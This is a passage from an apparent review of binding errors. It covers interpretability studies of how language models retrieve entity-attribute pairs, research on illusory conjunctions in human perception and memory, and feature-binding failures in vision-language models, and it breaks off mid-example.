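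These figures describe edited runs in which the experimenters made the signals conflict, so they are not error rates. When the experimenters instead made the position signal and one other signal point to the same group, the model consistently gave that group's item. A blurred position signal need not cause errors as long as another signal is working.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, mapped where the positional account holds on its own. They used questions about lists of ten groups, which Gemma-2-2B answered with over 98% accuracy. For each pair of prompts, they copied activations in both directions, and the answers followed the position both times in only 24% of pairs. They then searched for a large set of prompts in which nearly every pair passed this test. The set consisted mainly of questions about the first three groups and the last, and the prompts left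 out were mainly about groups 4 to 9.

On new prompts, a rule based only on the group's place in the list selected sets in which 81% of pairs worked. A classifier using features of the model's activations reached 97%. Something besides the group's place in the list therefore affects whether the model relies on position, but Li and colleagues do not identify it.

Tang and colleagues saw the same spread around the right place when objects move between boxes. When they erased the signal in CodeLlama-13B that an object had been put into a box, the model named an object one place away from the right one in about 80% of the resulting errors. In another 10%, it listed objects in order from the start of the text. Instructions to remove an object also lowered the scores of objects in other boxes, and more so in boxes close to the one in the question. Giving CodeLlama two worked examples first made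 this effect much weaker, though it remained in Gemma-2-9B. Results from prompts without examples may therefore not apply to prompts that have them.

### The mixture as a formula

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise the three mechanisms in a formula that gives every group i in the list a score:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · 1{i = l} + w_ref · 1{i = r}

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. N is a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, centred on p with width σ. The terms in braces equal 1 for the group in question and 0 for all others, so the lexical and reflexive signals each give a bonus to a single group. The size of each bonus depends on where that group is. The width also varies with the place in a list of n groups:

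σ = α(p/n)² + β(p/n) + γ

A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers fitted the weights to Gemma-2-2B's behaviour on the music task, using 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r. They then compared the formula's probabilities with the model's on held-out combinations. A similarity of 1 means the two distributions are identical.

| Version of the formula | Question asks for first item | Middle item | Last item |
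|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, but position picks one exact group | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| No lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| No positional signal | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

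The paper mainly compares the full formula, which averages 0.95, with exact position alone, which averages 0.44, below the 0.50 for a uniform guess. This exaggerates the gap, because exact position fails largely by putting all its probability on one group and none on its neighbours. With a Gaussian spread over nearby groups, position alone reaches 0.69 to 0.84. A tag view that allows for blurred tags would be closer to this version, so the gain from that range to 0.95 is the fairer measure of what the other two signals add.

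The formula also simplifies by adding the three signals together, although they interact in the model. A lexical signal close to the positional one became stronger and weakened the positional one, and a reflexive signal suppressed a nearby lexical signal. The good fit suggests that these interactions matter little on average. On Qwen2.5-7B the full formula did almost as well, at 0.92 to 0.95 across two tasks.

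This example shows how the signals work together, using invented numbers rather than values from the fitted model. Suppose that the right answer is in group 10 of 20, the Gaussian has a width of 3, and the positional weight is 30. The Gaussian peaks at 1/(3√(2π)) ≈ 0.133, which gives group 10 a score of about 3.99. Groups 9 and 11 score only slightly less, at 3.77. Suppose also that the lexical and reflexive signals both point to group 10 and together add 2 to its score.

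| | Group 10 | Groups 9 and 11, each | Groups 8 and 12, each | All others together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| With the bonus of 2 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The bonus triples the probability of the right item but does not change how the remaining probability is distributed. Groups 9 and 11 get 47% of it with or without the bonus. Losing the lexical and reflexive signals would therefore make errors more frequent, but not further from the right item.

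At the start of a list, the positional signal is enough to retrieve the right item. If the target is group 1, a Gaussian with a width of 1 is narrower and taller, and the right item gets a probability of 0.99 without any bonus.

Group 10 has the highest probability in both rows of the table, so a model that always gave its most likely answer would be right every time. But the researchers fitted the formula to averages over many prompts. Scores on a single prompt will differ from those averages, and a lead as small as 0.23 to 0.18 could easily disappear.

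### Filler text and "lost in the middle"

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested less artificial prompts by putting filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups. Gemma-2-2B's mix of mechanisms barely changed at first, even when the text was ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical signal weakened and the model relied slightly more on position, although the positional signal was also becoming more diffuse. At about 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained about groups in the first half of the list, except for the first group. More remained about groups in the second half.

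The researchers suggest that this may explain "lost in the middle", the tendency of language models to make poor use of information in the middle of a long text, which Nelson Liu and colleagues described in 2024. A weaker lexical signal and a noisier positional one would together make items in the middle hard to retrieve. The explanation is plausible but unproven, since the experiment measured which signals the model followed, not how often it failed. The pattern with the most filler also does not quite match "lost in the middle", because it affects nearly the whole first half of the list.

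Other explanations involve position bias rather than binding. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) shows that transformers are biased toward the beginning and end of a text before any training. Each token can attend only to earlier ones, so the first tokens have the most routes by which to influence the output. The last token has a direct route through its own residual stream. Untrained Qwen2 and GPT-2 networks showed the resulting U-shaped bias, which was the same with and without positional encoding, the information a transformer receives about token positions. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga et al., 2026) also derives U-shaped profiles from the architecture, but includes positional encoding among the causes.

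These theories concern how much influence each part of the text has. They could explain why a model neglects a fact in the middle, but they do not address which attribute belongs to which entity, so they do not explain why the model would replace that fact with the one next to it. The two kinds of explanation are compatible, because a model may learn to mark positions less precisely where the architecture gives them less influence.

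### Counting facts

The positional mechanism could be counting several different things: tokens, names or statements. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, finds that it counts statements. The basic experiment has three steps:

1. Give the model a list of facts, such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." Record the residual stream at the last token when the question is about Alice, and again when it is about Bob.
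2. Average the difference between the two over many lists. The result is a vector for moving from the first fact to the second.
3. Add this vector once while the model answers a question about the first fact of a new list, with new names and foods.

If the vector encodes the order of mention, the model should give the second food in the new list. The model often did so in tests with four facts per list and vectors for every pair of places. Random vectors of the same length almost never produced this result.

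| | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation between questions explained by order of mention | 66% | 29% | 49% |
| Vector produced the intended answer | 84% | 54% | 36% |
| Two-subject lists, vector chosen by order of facts | 65% | 34% | 12% |
| Two-subject lists, vector chosen by order of names | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the two-subject lists, a name's position can differ from its fact's position. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. Only vectors that treated Carol's fact as the second one worked. Zhou also lengthened some facts with extra words, so that a fact's place in the order no longer matched its usual distance from the question. The answers followed order more often than distance, by 72 percentage points in Qwen, 59 in Gemma and 28 in Llama.

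The same experiments suggest that the blur in long lists arises because the vectors for successive positions get closer together along the list. In lists of eight facts, the gap between the vectors for the last two positions was 0.44 times the gap between the first two in Qwen, 0.25 times in Llama and 0.13 times in Gemma. The closer a position's vector was to its nearest neighbour, the less reliably a vector could steer the model to that position, and this spacing explained 82% of the variation in success within each model. Success was highest for the first fact, fell towards the middle and usually rose slightly at the last fact, which has a neighbour on only one side.

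Feng and Steinhardt similarly found that a model confuses tags when an experimenter moves them close together, but here the crowding arises without any editing. Zhou relates this crowding to the success of edits and leaves open whether it relates to mistakes in ordinary runs.

These results appear to conflict with the lexical mechanism. In the layers where the vector works best, the name in the question added little information about the model's state beyond the order of mention. But most of these lists had only four facts, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues also find that the model relies mostly on position in short lists. The names did determine the model's state in early layers. Zhou found a similar sequence during the training of OLMo-2-7B, which first distinguished questions by the person they named and had switched to order of mention by 42 billion tokens.

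### The effect of positional encoding

Most of the models in these studies use rotary positional encoding (RoPE) in every layer. RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its token's position, so how well a query matches a key depends partly on the distance between their tokens. Many newer models vary the encoding across layers or leave it out of some. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the paired-prompt experiment on 22 models to test whether these differences change how models retrieve bound items.

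The ratio of answers that followed position to answers that followed the lexical or reflexive signal was 0.59 or more in all 13 models with uniform RoPE and 0.53 or less in all nine models with mixed encodings. Among answers that followed one of the three signals, position accounted for 65% in Qwen2.5-72B and 22% in Gemma-4-2B. The gap between the two groups of models is narrow, and it appears in the average over tasks but not in every task. In most models, a large share of answers followed none of the three signals.

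Models from different families differ in much more than their encoding. Enouen and Galhotra therefore also studied three small models that other researchers had trained in the same way except for their attention layers. In two of them, half of the layers were local and could attend only to a window of 128 tokens. The table gives results for the versions trained on texts of up to 16,000 tokens.

| | RoPE everywhere, no local layers | RoPE everywhere, half the layers local | RoPE in local layers only |
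|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of positional to other answers | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Probe accuracy for an item's place in the list | 94.8% | 91.6% | 82.7% |
| Probe accuracy for the object paired with it | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| Finding one key among four with no words in common | 97.0% | 92.6% | 88.2% |
| The same, when the keys share two of their four words | 84.6% | 75.4% | 57.4% |
| Returning several values for one key | 35.0% | 44.0% | 80.8% |

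Removing RoPE from the non-local layers made the model rely less on position, but introducing local layers alone did not. The probes suggest this is because the layers that can attend to the whole list no longer receive direct information about position, so the model represents an item's place less precisely while its record of the paired object remains intact.

The last three rows come from ordinary, unedited runs, so they are more relevant to real errors. The model with RoPE only in local layers was much better at collecting several values, a task with no competitors to rule out. But it was worse at picking one key out of four, and the gap was largest when the keys were similar.

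The researchers also sorted the wrong answers from versions of the models trained on longer texts. When keys shared two words, 82% of this model's errors were swaps, meaning values that belonged to a competing key. It made swaps on about 44% of all prompts, compared with about 15% for the model with RoPE everywhere and no local layers.

The model with local layers and RoPE everywhere also lost accuracy on similar keys, although it had not become less positional. About half of its errors gave no value from the text and were mostly repetitive output. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show by itself that the mix of mechanisms has changed.

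Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, present evidence that relying on content has advantages over relying on position in long texts. They trained small transformers on two puzzles with the same structure. One required the model to jump back a given number of places, and the other required it to jump back to a matching letter. Both these models and existing language models could solve the letter puzzle on much longer inputs than the number puzzle.

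This seems to contradict the filler experiment, in which the lexical signal weakened instead. However, Urrutia and colleagues tested jumps over an exact number of tokens, whereas the positional mechanism for bound items counts groups or facts. Filler adds tokens but not groups, so it disrupts a count of groups less than it disrupts a measure of distance in tokens.

### Where the two views predict different errors

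The competing-signals view keeps much of the tag view. In a list of two or three pairs, almost every group is at the beginning or end, where position works well, so the results of the early experiments on short prompts still hold. The questions in those experiments also asked for the last item in each group, which a model hardly needs the reflexive mechanism to retrieve. The newer work disputes the claim that one kind of tag is enough for long lists and for questions in either direction.

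Both views predict that errors in the middle of a long list will often be swaps with a neighbour. They differ more clearly on cases where two entities have similar names. If the lexical signal is partly independent of position, the model could answer with a fact about a similarly named entity anywhere in the list. In the illustrative calculation, moving the bonus from group 10 to group 15 would raise group 15's probability from 0.01 to 0.08, higher than that of groups much closer to the target.

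Similar names could also cause errors on the tag view, because a model has to match the name in the question to a name in the list before it can find the tag, and it might match the wrong one. But if the model uses the name only to find a tag, similar names should cause about as many errors at the ends of a list as in the middle. If the lexical signal competes with position, they should cause more errors in the middle, where position is weak, and more in models with mixed positional encodings.

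Reversing the question provides another test. On the competing-signals view, "Who loves tea?" and "What does Tim love?" depend on different mechanisms, so a model could answer one correctly and the other incorrectly for the same pair. This would be less likely if the model relied on a single shared tag.

The results on similar keys fit the prediction about positional encodings, but they do not show what happens in the middle of a list, because Enouen and Galhotra sorted wrong answers by whether they belonged to a competing key, not by that key's position. A more direct test would place a similar name far from the target in a long list and record whether the unedited model's wrong answers belong to the target's neighbours or to the similar name.

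## Illusory conjunctions in human perception and memory

Psychologists have studied swaps in people since the late 1970s. Their central finding is the illusory conjunction. For example, someone who has briefly seen a red T and a green O may report a green T. Much of their work deals with how to show that a wrong answer comes from a lost pairing and not from a guess or a misread item, a problem that also arises with models.

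### Feature integration theory

Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that people perceive objects in two stages. In the first, the visual system registers features such as colour and orientation automatically, across the whole scene at once, and codes each kind of feature separately. In the second, the person focuses attention on one location and perceives the features there as a single object. "Attention" here means concentrating on one thing at a time, unlike attention in a transformer.

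In *Visual Coding of Features and Objects*, Anne Treisman describes a "master map" of locations that connects the separate feature maps. A person who spreads attention over a whole display can tell from the feature maps that it contains something red and something vertical, but not whether the red thing is the vertical one.

In Treisman and Gelade's visual search experiments, participants looking for a target with a unique colour or shape took only about 3 milliseconds longer for each extra item in the display. When the target differed from the other items only in how it combined colour and shape, each extra item added 29 milliseconds if the target was present and 67 if it was absent. This is roughly what we would expect if people checked the items one by one and stopped when they found the target, on average halfway through.

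Treisman reports later results in which people found some combinations of features, such as colour and size, much faster than others. She suggests that they can reject a whole group of items by a single feature, for instance by ignoring everything that moves from side to side. Fast search for a combination therefore doesn't prove that people can bind features without attention.

A second set of experiments tested whether people can know what is present without knowing where it is. Participants saw a brief display, then reported which of two possible targets it contained and where the target was. Some targets had a unique feature, such as the colour orange in a display of red and blue letters. Others combined a colour and a shape that both appeared elsewhere in the display. The table gives the median probability of identifying the target correctly when both kinds of target were shown for equal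 times. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Where the person placed the target | Target with a unique feature | Target with a unique combination |
|---|---|---|
| Correct location | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Next to it | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Farther away | 0.75 | 0.45 |

People who badly misplaced a unique feature could still often identify it. When the target was a combination of features, people who badly misplaced it identified it no better than chance. This fits the claim that people must locate features to combine them, but not to detect them.

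### The 1982 experiments

If attention joins features, people who cannot attend to each object should sometimes join features wrongly. Treisman and Schmidt (1982) tested this prediction in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*. In their best-known task, a row of three coloured letters between two black digits appeared for about 200 milliseconds. Participants had to report the digits first, which forced them to spread their attention across the row. They then reported any letters they had seen and the letters' colours.

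Treisman says that participants reported illusory conjunctions on about a third of trials, nearly as often as they reported correct combinations. They much less often combined a feature from the display with one that was not there. The researchers adjusted the exposure time to make the task suitably hard, so this rate does not show how often people make such errors in everyday life. *Demystifying visual awareness* points out that people make no errors if such a task is too easy and guess if it is too hard.

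Parts of shapes can also recombine. Treisman and a colleague asked people to look for a dollar sign in displays that contained only S's and diagonal lines. They often reported seeing one, but much less often when the display contained only S's or only lines. They saw just as many illusory dollar signs when the lines were the sides of triangles, which suggests that the visual system had split the triangles into lines. In a later study, young children saw illusory dollar signs with separate lines but not with triangles.

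### Using intrusions to correct for guessing

Some apparent illusory conjunctions will be guesses. A participant who sees a T but misses its colour may guess one that happens to belong to another letter. The standard way to estimate how often this happens is to count intrusions, which in this task are reports of colours that appeared nowhere in the display. An absent colour cannot come from miscombining the displayed letters and colours, so intrusions indicate how often people guess or misperceive a colour.

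Suppose that there are five possible colours and that the three letters all have different ones. Two of the four wrong answers for the T are then colours of other letters, and two are absent from the display. Someone who guesses at random will produce swaps and intrusions equally often. If a participant makes 30 swaps and 10 intrusions, about 10 of the swaps are probably guesses and 20 need another explanation. In general:

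estimated binding errors = swaps − intrusions × (wrong colours present / colours absent)

The correction for guessing depends on how many of the possible colours are absent from the display. With ten possible colours, seven are absent, so 10 intrusions would imply only about three guessed swaps. The better estimate is therefore about 27 binding errors among the 30 swaps, not the 20 left by subtracting all 10 intrusions.

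The dollar-sign experiment makes a similar correction by comparing displays that contain both S's and lines with displays that contain only one of the two. The second kind shows how often people report a dollar sign when one of its parts is missing.

Both corrections can fail. The formula assumes that people guess from all the possible colours, but someone who noticed red, green and blue and lost track of where each colour was might guess only from those three. That person would make many swaps and no intrusions. These would still be binding errors, because the person had the features but lost the pairing, but the person would not have *seen* a green T.

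It is harder to establish whether people see the false object or only infer it. *The eye that binds* reports three tests of illusory conjunctions. In one, participants freely reported the colours and identities of two letters. Individuals varied widely, but most made more conjunction errors than other errors. Participants tended to report the left letter first and were more accurate and confident about it, yet they made more conjunction errors on it than on the right one. This is some evidence of real misperception, since guessing should cause more errors on the letter people saw less well.

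### A patient who miscombined features

One striking case is R.M., a man who had two strokes that damaged the parietal lobes on both sides of his brain. These areas help people perceive where things are. Friedman-Hill, Robertson and Treisman (1995), in *Parietal Contributions to Visual Feature Binding*, found that he combined colours and shapes wrongly even when he could look at them freely. When shown a red X and a yellow O, he might report a yellow X. He also could not judge where objects were, either in absolute terms or relative to one another.

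UC Davis' *Patient Reveals Clues to How Brain 'Binds' Images Together* includes the patient's own descriptions, such as "it keeps shifting colors" and "the color is floating off to one side". These sound more like changes in what he saw than guesses.

In further tests, reported in *The Interaction of Spatial and Object Pathways* (Robertson et al., 1997), R.M. made many illusory conjunctions even when he looked directly at one of two letters and had up to ten seconds to respond. He could find a Q among O's, which requires only detecting the Q's tail. But he had great difficulty finding an O among Q's, because noticing the one circle without a tail requires knowing which circle each tail belongs to.

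R.M. made far fewer binding errors when Robertson and colleagues showed him items one after another. He could then use time instead of location to keep the items' features apart, so he had not entirely lost the ability to bind features. The researchers also found signs that his brain still processed some spatial information he could not consciously use.

R.M. is only one patient, and his injuries also left him unable to reliably count more than one or two objects, even when he knew there were more. Some of his errors may therefore reflect difficulty seeing two objects at once. Still, brief exposure cannot explain his errors, because he had seconds rather than milliseconds to look.

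### Uncertainty about location

Ashby, Prinzmetal, Ivry and colleagues (1996), in *A Formal Theory of Feature Binding in Object Perception*, accept that people make binding errors but explain them differently. In their model, people identify the features correctly but are unsure exactly where each one is, so a colour may seem to be at the location of the wrong letter. The model fitted the data from two new experiments better than one based on Treisman and Schmidt's account. Ashby and colleagues also called the traditional method of detecting illusory conjunctions "fundamentally flawed".

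A much simpler model illustrates the idea. Suppose that two letters are a distance d apart, and that a person perceives the colour of one letter at a slightly wrong place, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ. If the person assigns the colour to whichever letter seems nearer, then:

probability of a binding error = Φ(−d / 2σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The person makes an error about 2% of the time when σ is a quarter of d, 16% when σ is half of d, and 31% when σ equals d. As the letters get closer together, the error rate approaches 50%, the same as guessing. Attention could reduce errors in this model by making perceived locations more precise.

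Distance therefore tests the two accounts. If features are not tied to locations without attention, a colour should combine with a distant letter about as often as with a nearby one. Treisman and Schmidt found no effect of distance. Ivry and Prinzmetal (1991), in *Effect of Feature Similarity on Illusory Conjunctions*, note that people generally make more illusory conjunctions between closer items, although the effect is small when both letters lie between two digits that the person must report. Treisman and Schmidt could have missed the effect because attention was spread evenly across the row.

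*The structure of illusory conjunctions reveals hierarchical binding of multipart objects* offers a similar explanation, in which people sample features from the region their attention selects and pick up features of neighbouring objects when that region is too wide. The study also concludes that people bind complex objects in levels, first joining features into parts and then parts into wholes. Closeness within this hierarchy may therefore matter as well as distance on the page.

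The evidence is mixed on whether illusory conjunctions are more common between similar items. Treisman found that people were as likely to wrongly give a large filled triangle the blue of a small outlined circle as the blue of another large triangle. But Ivry and Prinzmetal found more illusory conjunctions between similar colours and between similar letters.

More recently, *Interactions between the fovea and the periphery shape misbinding of visual features* reported that people misbound features at the edge of their vision even without a brief exposure. Their perception alternated between the correct combination and a false one. The features in the centre and at the edge were very similar and close together, which the paper suggests may lead people to see the whole display as uniform.

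### Are illusory conjunctions real?

Donk (1999), in *Illusory conjunctions are an illusion*, argued that researchers mistake a different error for misbinding in the usual experiments. In the display with a red T and a green O, a participant asked for the colour of the T may mistake the O for a T, correctly see that it is green, and report a green T. This report looks exactly like an illusory conjunction, but the participant has paired the colour with the right object and misidentified the letter.

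Counting reports of absent colours does not correct for cases where a person reports the colour of the wrong letter, because that colour is always in the display. In four experiments, Donk changed the task to separate these errors from binding errors, and concluded that conjunction errors between colour and letter identity did not come from faulty binding. Two further experiments with a more typical task produced data that resembled illusory conjunctions, but Donk attributed them to confusion between letters.

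Prinzmetal, Diedrichsen and Ivry (2001), in *Illusory conjunctions are alive and well*, replied that people do sometimes confuse letters in this way but that many other findings do not fit the explanation. Donk answered in the same journal that year with *Illusory Conjunctions Die Hard*.

Donk's argument is a good reason to distrust swap counts when researchers did not check whether people recognised the items, but it is less convincing as an explanation of all the evidence. If people reported dollar signs only because an S looks like one, they should have reported about as many in displays that contained only S's. Confusion between letters also does not easily explain why R.M. made far fewer errors when he saw items one at a time.

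Researchers also dispute whether a lack of attention causes the errors. In Treisman and Schmidt's data, conjunction errors outnumbered intrusions only when participants had a demanding task. Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory conjunctions*, object that the demanding condition also differed in exposure time, how sure people were about where items would appear, and how soon they could report them. Any of these could have caused the extra errors. *Demystifying visual awareness* suggests instead that people have enough attention, but the combined task of identifying all the digits and letters is too complex to carry out at once.

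There is fairly strong evidence, especially from patient R.M., that people sometimes miscombine features they perceived correctly. It is harder to show that focused attention prevents these errors, because its effects are difficult to separate from those of location, time and task difficulty.

### Conjunction errors in memory

Treisman and Gelade suggested that illusory conjunctions can also form in memory, when a person perceives an object correctly but later, through forgetting or interference, recombines its features with those of another object.

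In the 1990s, Mark Reinitz and colleagues tested this with recognition memory. Participants studied words or faces, then said which items on a second list they had seen before. Some items on that list were new but combined parts of two studied items. For example, a person who had studied "toothbrush" and "heartache" might wrongly recognise "toothache".

The comparison item, such as "toothpick", has one studied part and one new part. It shows how often people say yes because one part is familiar, which is roughly the role of intrusions in the perception experiments. Reinitz and colleagues found that people accepted full recombinations more often than these items. They also found that people who had divided their attention while studying faces were worse at telling the originals from recombinations.

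This correction is weaker than the one for perception. An item with two familiar parts may simply feel more familiar than an item with one, so a person could accept "toothache" without having joined its parts in memory. People also answer yes or no in a recognition test, whereas a swap requires them to produce another item's attribute.

### Swaps in visual working memory

In tests of visual working memory, which holds what a person has just seen for a few seconds, participants report an attribute of an object. In a 2009 test by Paul Bays, Raquel Catalao and Masud Husain, participants saw an array of coloured squares. After a short delay, a cue marked the location of one square, and participants chose its colour from a continuous colour wheel.

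A wrong answer could have three sources. The person might remember the right square imprecisely, report the colour of another square, or guess. Bays and colleagues separated these with a mixture model, which gives the probability density of an answer x as:

p(x) = a · φ(x − t) + b · (1/m) · Σ φ(x − nᵢ) + g · 1/(2π)

Colours are angles on the wheel, t is the colour of the cued square, and n₁ to nₘ are the colours of the m other squares. The function φ is a bell-shaped curve wrapped around the circle, and its width measures how imprecise people's memories are. The weights a, b and g are the shares of answers that come from the cued square, swaps and guesses, and they add up to one.

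The mixture model is necessary because a guess can easily land near another square's colour. Suppose there are six squares and a researcher counts any answer within 15 degrees of another square's colour as a swap. The bands around the other five colours cover up to 150 of the wheel's 360 degrees, so up to 42% of guesses would count as swaps. The mixture model instead tests whether answers cluster around the other colours more than guesses would. It estimates the overall share of swaps but cannot determine with certainty whether any single answer was one.

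Bays and colleagues found that swaps became more common as the number of squares grew. Earlier models had no term for swaps, so they counted many of these answers as guesses. Later studies have also found answers clustered around the features of other items. *People with higher autistic traits show stronger binding for color–shape associations* describes these answers as failures to retrieve the correct item from memory.

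The mixture model does not explain why people report the wrong item. They might have bound the colour to the wrong location, or forgotten the cued square and deliberately reported one that they remembered. In a review of research on binding in working memory, Schneegans and Bays (2018) discuss another possibility, that memories of all features are noisy. A person might then remember every pairing correctly but the locations too vaguely to tell which square was cued.

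In 2022, Jessica McMaster and colleagues tested these possibilities by separately varying how precisely people remembered the feature used as the cue and the feature they had to report. The number of swaps depended on how precisely people remembered the cue feature, not the reported feature. The results fit well with a model in which noisy memory of the cue features causes all the swaps. In this model, two items are easy to confuse when their cues are similar, which agrees with other findings that crowding items together produces more swaps.

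Location may not be the only thing that holds features together in memory. Li, Fukuda and Barense (2022), in *Independent features form integrated objects*, found that distractors disrupted people's memory for which features belonged together when the distractors shared visual features with the target objects, but not when they shared the targets' locations. The study also found strong evidence that people integrated rough memories of features, but less evidence that they integrated very precise ones. A person may therefore remember an object's exact colour and shape without remembering the combination as precisely.

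### Predictions to test on models

If binding errors in models resemble those in people, models should make more of them as the number of items grows. Testing this requires comparing swaps with intrusions, because adding items could also make a model miss some and guess. Navon and Ehrlich's objection also applies here. Adding items to an image usually makes them smaller or more crowded, and adding pairs to a prompt makes it longer, so experimenters need to vary the number of items or pairs separately from size, crowding and prompt length.

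Models should also swap attributes more often between items that are close together or similar, but items can have similar cues or similar answers. In the question "Where does Alice live?", the name is the cue and the country is the answer. The working memory results predict more swaps between people with similar names. They give less reason to expect more swaps between people who live in similar countries, although Ivry and Prinzmetal's results with similar colours leave this possible. An experimenter also has to check that the model can tell the items apart when each appears alone, since otherwise Donk's explanation would apply.

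Finally, errors should become rarer when a model can process one item at a time. The closest human parallel is R.M., who could bind features across time but not across space. To test this in a model that takes images, an experimenter could show the objects in separate pictures, or crop the image to one object before asking about it. If the model still named the wrong colour for an object shown alone, the error would be in recognising the colour, not in binding it.

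## The view that shared features interfere, tested on vision-language models

A vision-language model describing a crowded picture may list a yellow X when the picture contains a green X and a yellow triangle. Campbell, Rane and colleagues argue in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) that such errors have the same origin as illusory conjunctions in people. In their view, a system that represents "yellow" the same way for every yellow object can mix up the features of objects it processes at the same time.

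### One code per feature or one per combination

The alternative is a separate code for every combination, which researchers call conjunctive coding. With 10 colours and 10 shapes, conjunctive coding takes 100 codes, while compositional coding, which uses shared codes, takes 20. Adding 10 textures raises these totals to 1,000 and 30. Shared codes also let a network apply what it learns about red triangles to other red things.

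Campbell and colleagues suggest that people avoid interference between shared codes by attending to one object at a time. If so, a model that processes the whole image at once should make the same errors people make when they see an image only briefly.

On this view, binding errors are evidence that a model has learned reusable features, because separate codes for each combination of features would not interfere. Campbell and colleagues also expect extra training on images with many objects to be a poor remedy, because any reduction in errors would come from replacing shared codes with combined ones, and the model would then generalise less well.

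Errors alone are weak evidence of shared codes, because a model might also make them by misreading small or crowded shapes. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* examines the codes more directly by showing Qwen2.5-VL-7B single letters, each in one of four shapes and one of four colours, and measuring how similar the model's activations are for each pair of combinations. If the codes are shared, a red T should be partly similar to both a red L and a blue T, whereas if they are combined, it should be no more similar to a red L than to a blue H.

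The measured similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern for shared codes and at 0.63 with the pattern for combined codes. The second figure is well above zero partly because in both patterns each combination is most similar to itself. The pattern for shared codes also fit better in LLaVA-1.5-7B (0.83 against 0.56) and Gemma-3-12B (0.62 against 0.46), though neither pattern fit Gemma especially well.

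### Search, counting and description

Campbell and colleagues gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, tasks that psychologists use with people. In one, the model had to say whether an image contained a target among 4 to 50 other objects. All four models always answered correctly when the target had a unique colour. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects and much less often with more. *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025) notes that the difference between these two kinds of search appears very reliably in people and other animals, which makes it useful for studying models whose internals researchers cannot inspect.

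However, the two searches differ in more than binding. A model can spot a unique colour without reading any letter, but to find the green L it has to tell Ls from Ts. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) used a better control in *Human-Like Attention?*, where they asked three small Google models to find a yellow square or cube among up to 255 other objects. The models made few errors on flat images when the target differed only in shape, so they could tell the shapes apart. When the distractors were blue squares, yellow circles and blue circles, error rates reached 40% to 50% in the largest displays.

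A search error may not be a binding error. A model that reports a green L when there is none may have combined the features of two distractors, but it could miss a green L just by overlooking it. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) found that errors on a similar letter task were almost all misses. GPT-4o was right on 50% of displays with 32 letters, the same score as a model that always answers "no". Zhang and colleagues found mostly false reports when the distractors were only blue squares and yellow circles, and mostly misses in some other conditions. A general bias towards answering "yes" or "no" could produce either pattern.

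The models in Zhang's study also missed about half the targets in the largest displays when all the objects were yellow squares or cubes and only the target had a plain surface. That search doesn't require binding colour to shape, so some of the difficulty must come from telling similar objects apart.

Newer models do much better. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were right on 98% of Wick's displays with 32 letters. The sharp decline that Campbell and colleagues found in 2024 was therefore a limit of the models they tested, not of vision-language models in general.

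The models Campbell and colleagues tested counted up to five objects well, but did much worse with six or more. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects looked the same. The researchers attribute this to interference between overlapping codes. But swapping attributes between identical objects changes nothing, so the errors on identical objects are failures to keep objects apart, not binding errors.

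In the most direct test, researchers asked models to list the colour and shape of every object in a scene. They counted *feature triplets*, sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features could report a yellow X. Errors increased with the number of triplets as well as with the number of objects, as the shared-code view predicts. But the error score was the number of changes needed to correct the list, so it combined swaps with omitted objects and misread colours.

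Campbell and colleagues also tested whether separating the objects helps. Models had to decide which of two pairs of objects had the same relations as a third pair, such as "same shape, different colour". GPT-4v listed every feature correctly on 85% of trials when all six objects were in one image, and on 100% when each pair had its own image. Its accuracy on the matching task also rose, from 91% to 99%.

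Separate images may also have given GPT-4v a more detailed view of each object, so the improvement may not come entirely from less interference. Binding errors also don't explain every failure on this task, since Gemini Ultra 1.5 listed all the features correctly in both conditions but chose the right pair only 56% and 60% of the time.

### Measuring binding in bits

A vision-language model has a vision encoder, which turns patches of the image into vectors, and a language model that reads those vectors. If the encoder does not preserve which colour goes with which shape, the language model cannot recover that pairing. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* introduces a way to measure how much of the pairing the encoder preserves.

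The measure uses two lists. The feature code F records which features are present in the scene, such as red, blue, square and circle. The object code O records which combinations are present, such as red square and blue circle. If Z is the network's representation of the scene, then:

binding information = H(O) − H(O | Z)

H(O) is the uncertainty about which combinations are present before anyone looks at Z, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options.

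Suppose that a scene contains either a red square and a blue circle or a blue square and a red circle, with equal probability. H(O) is then one bit. If the network adds up the features, both scenes have the same representation, the uncertainty remains one bit, and the binding information is zero. If the representation fully distinguishes the scenes, the binding information is one bit. If it always leaves an observer 90% sure of the right scene, the remaining uncertainty is:

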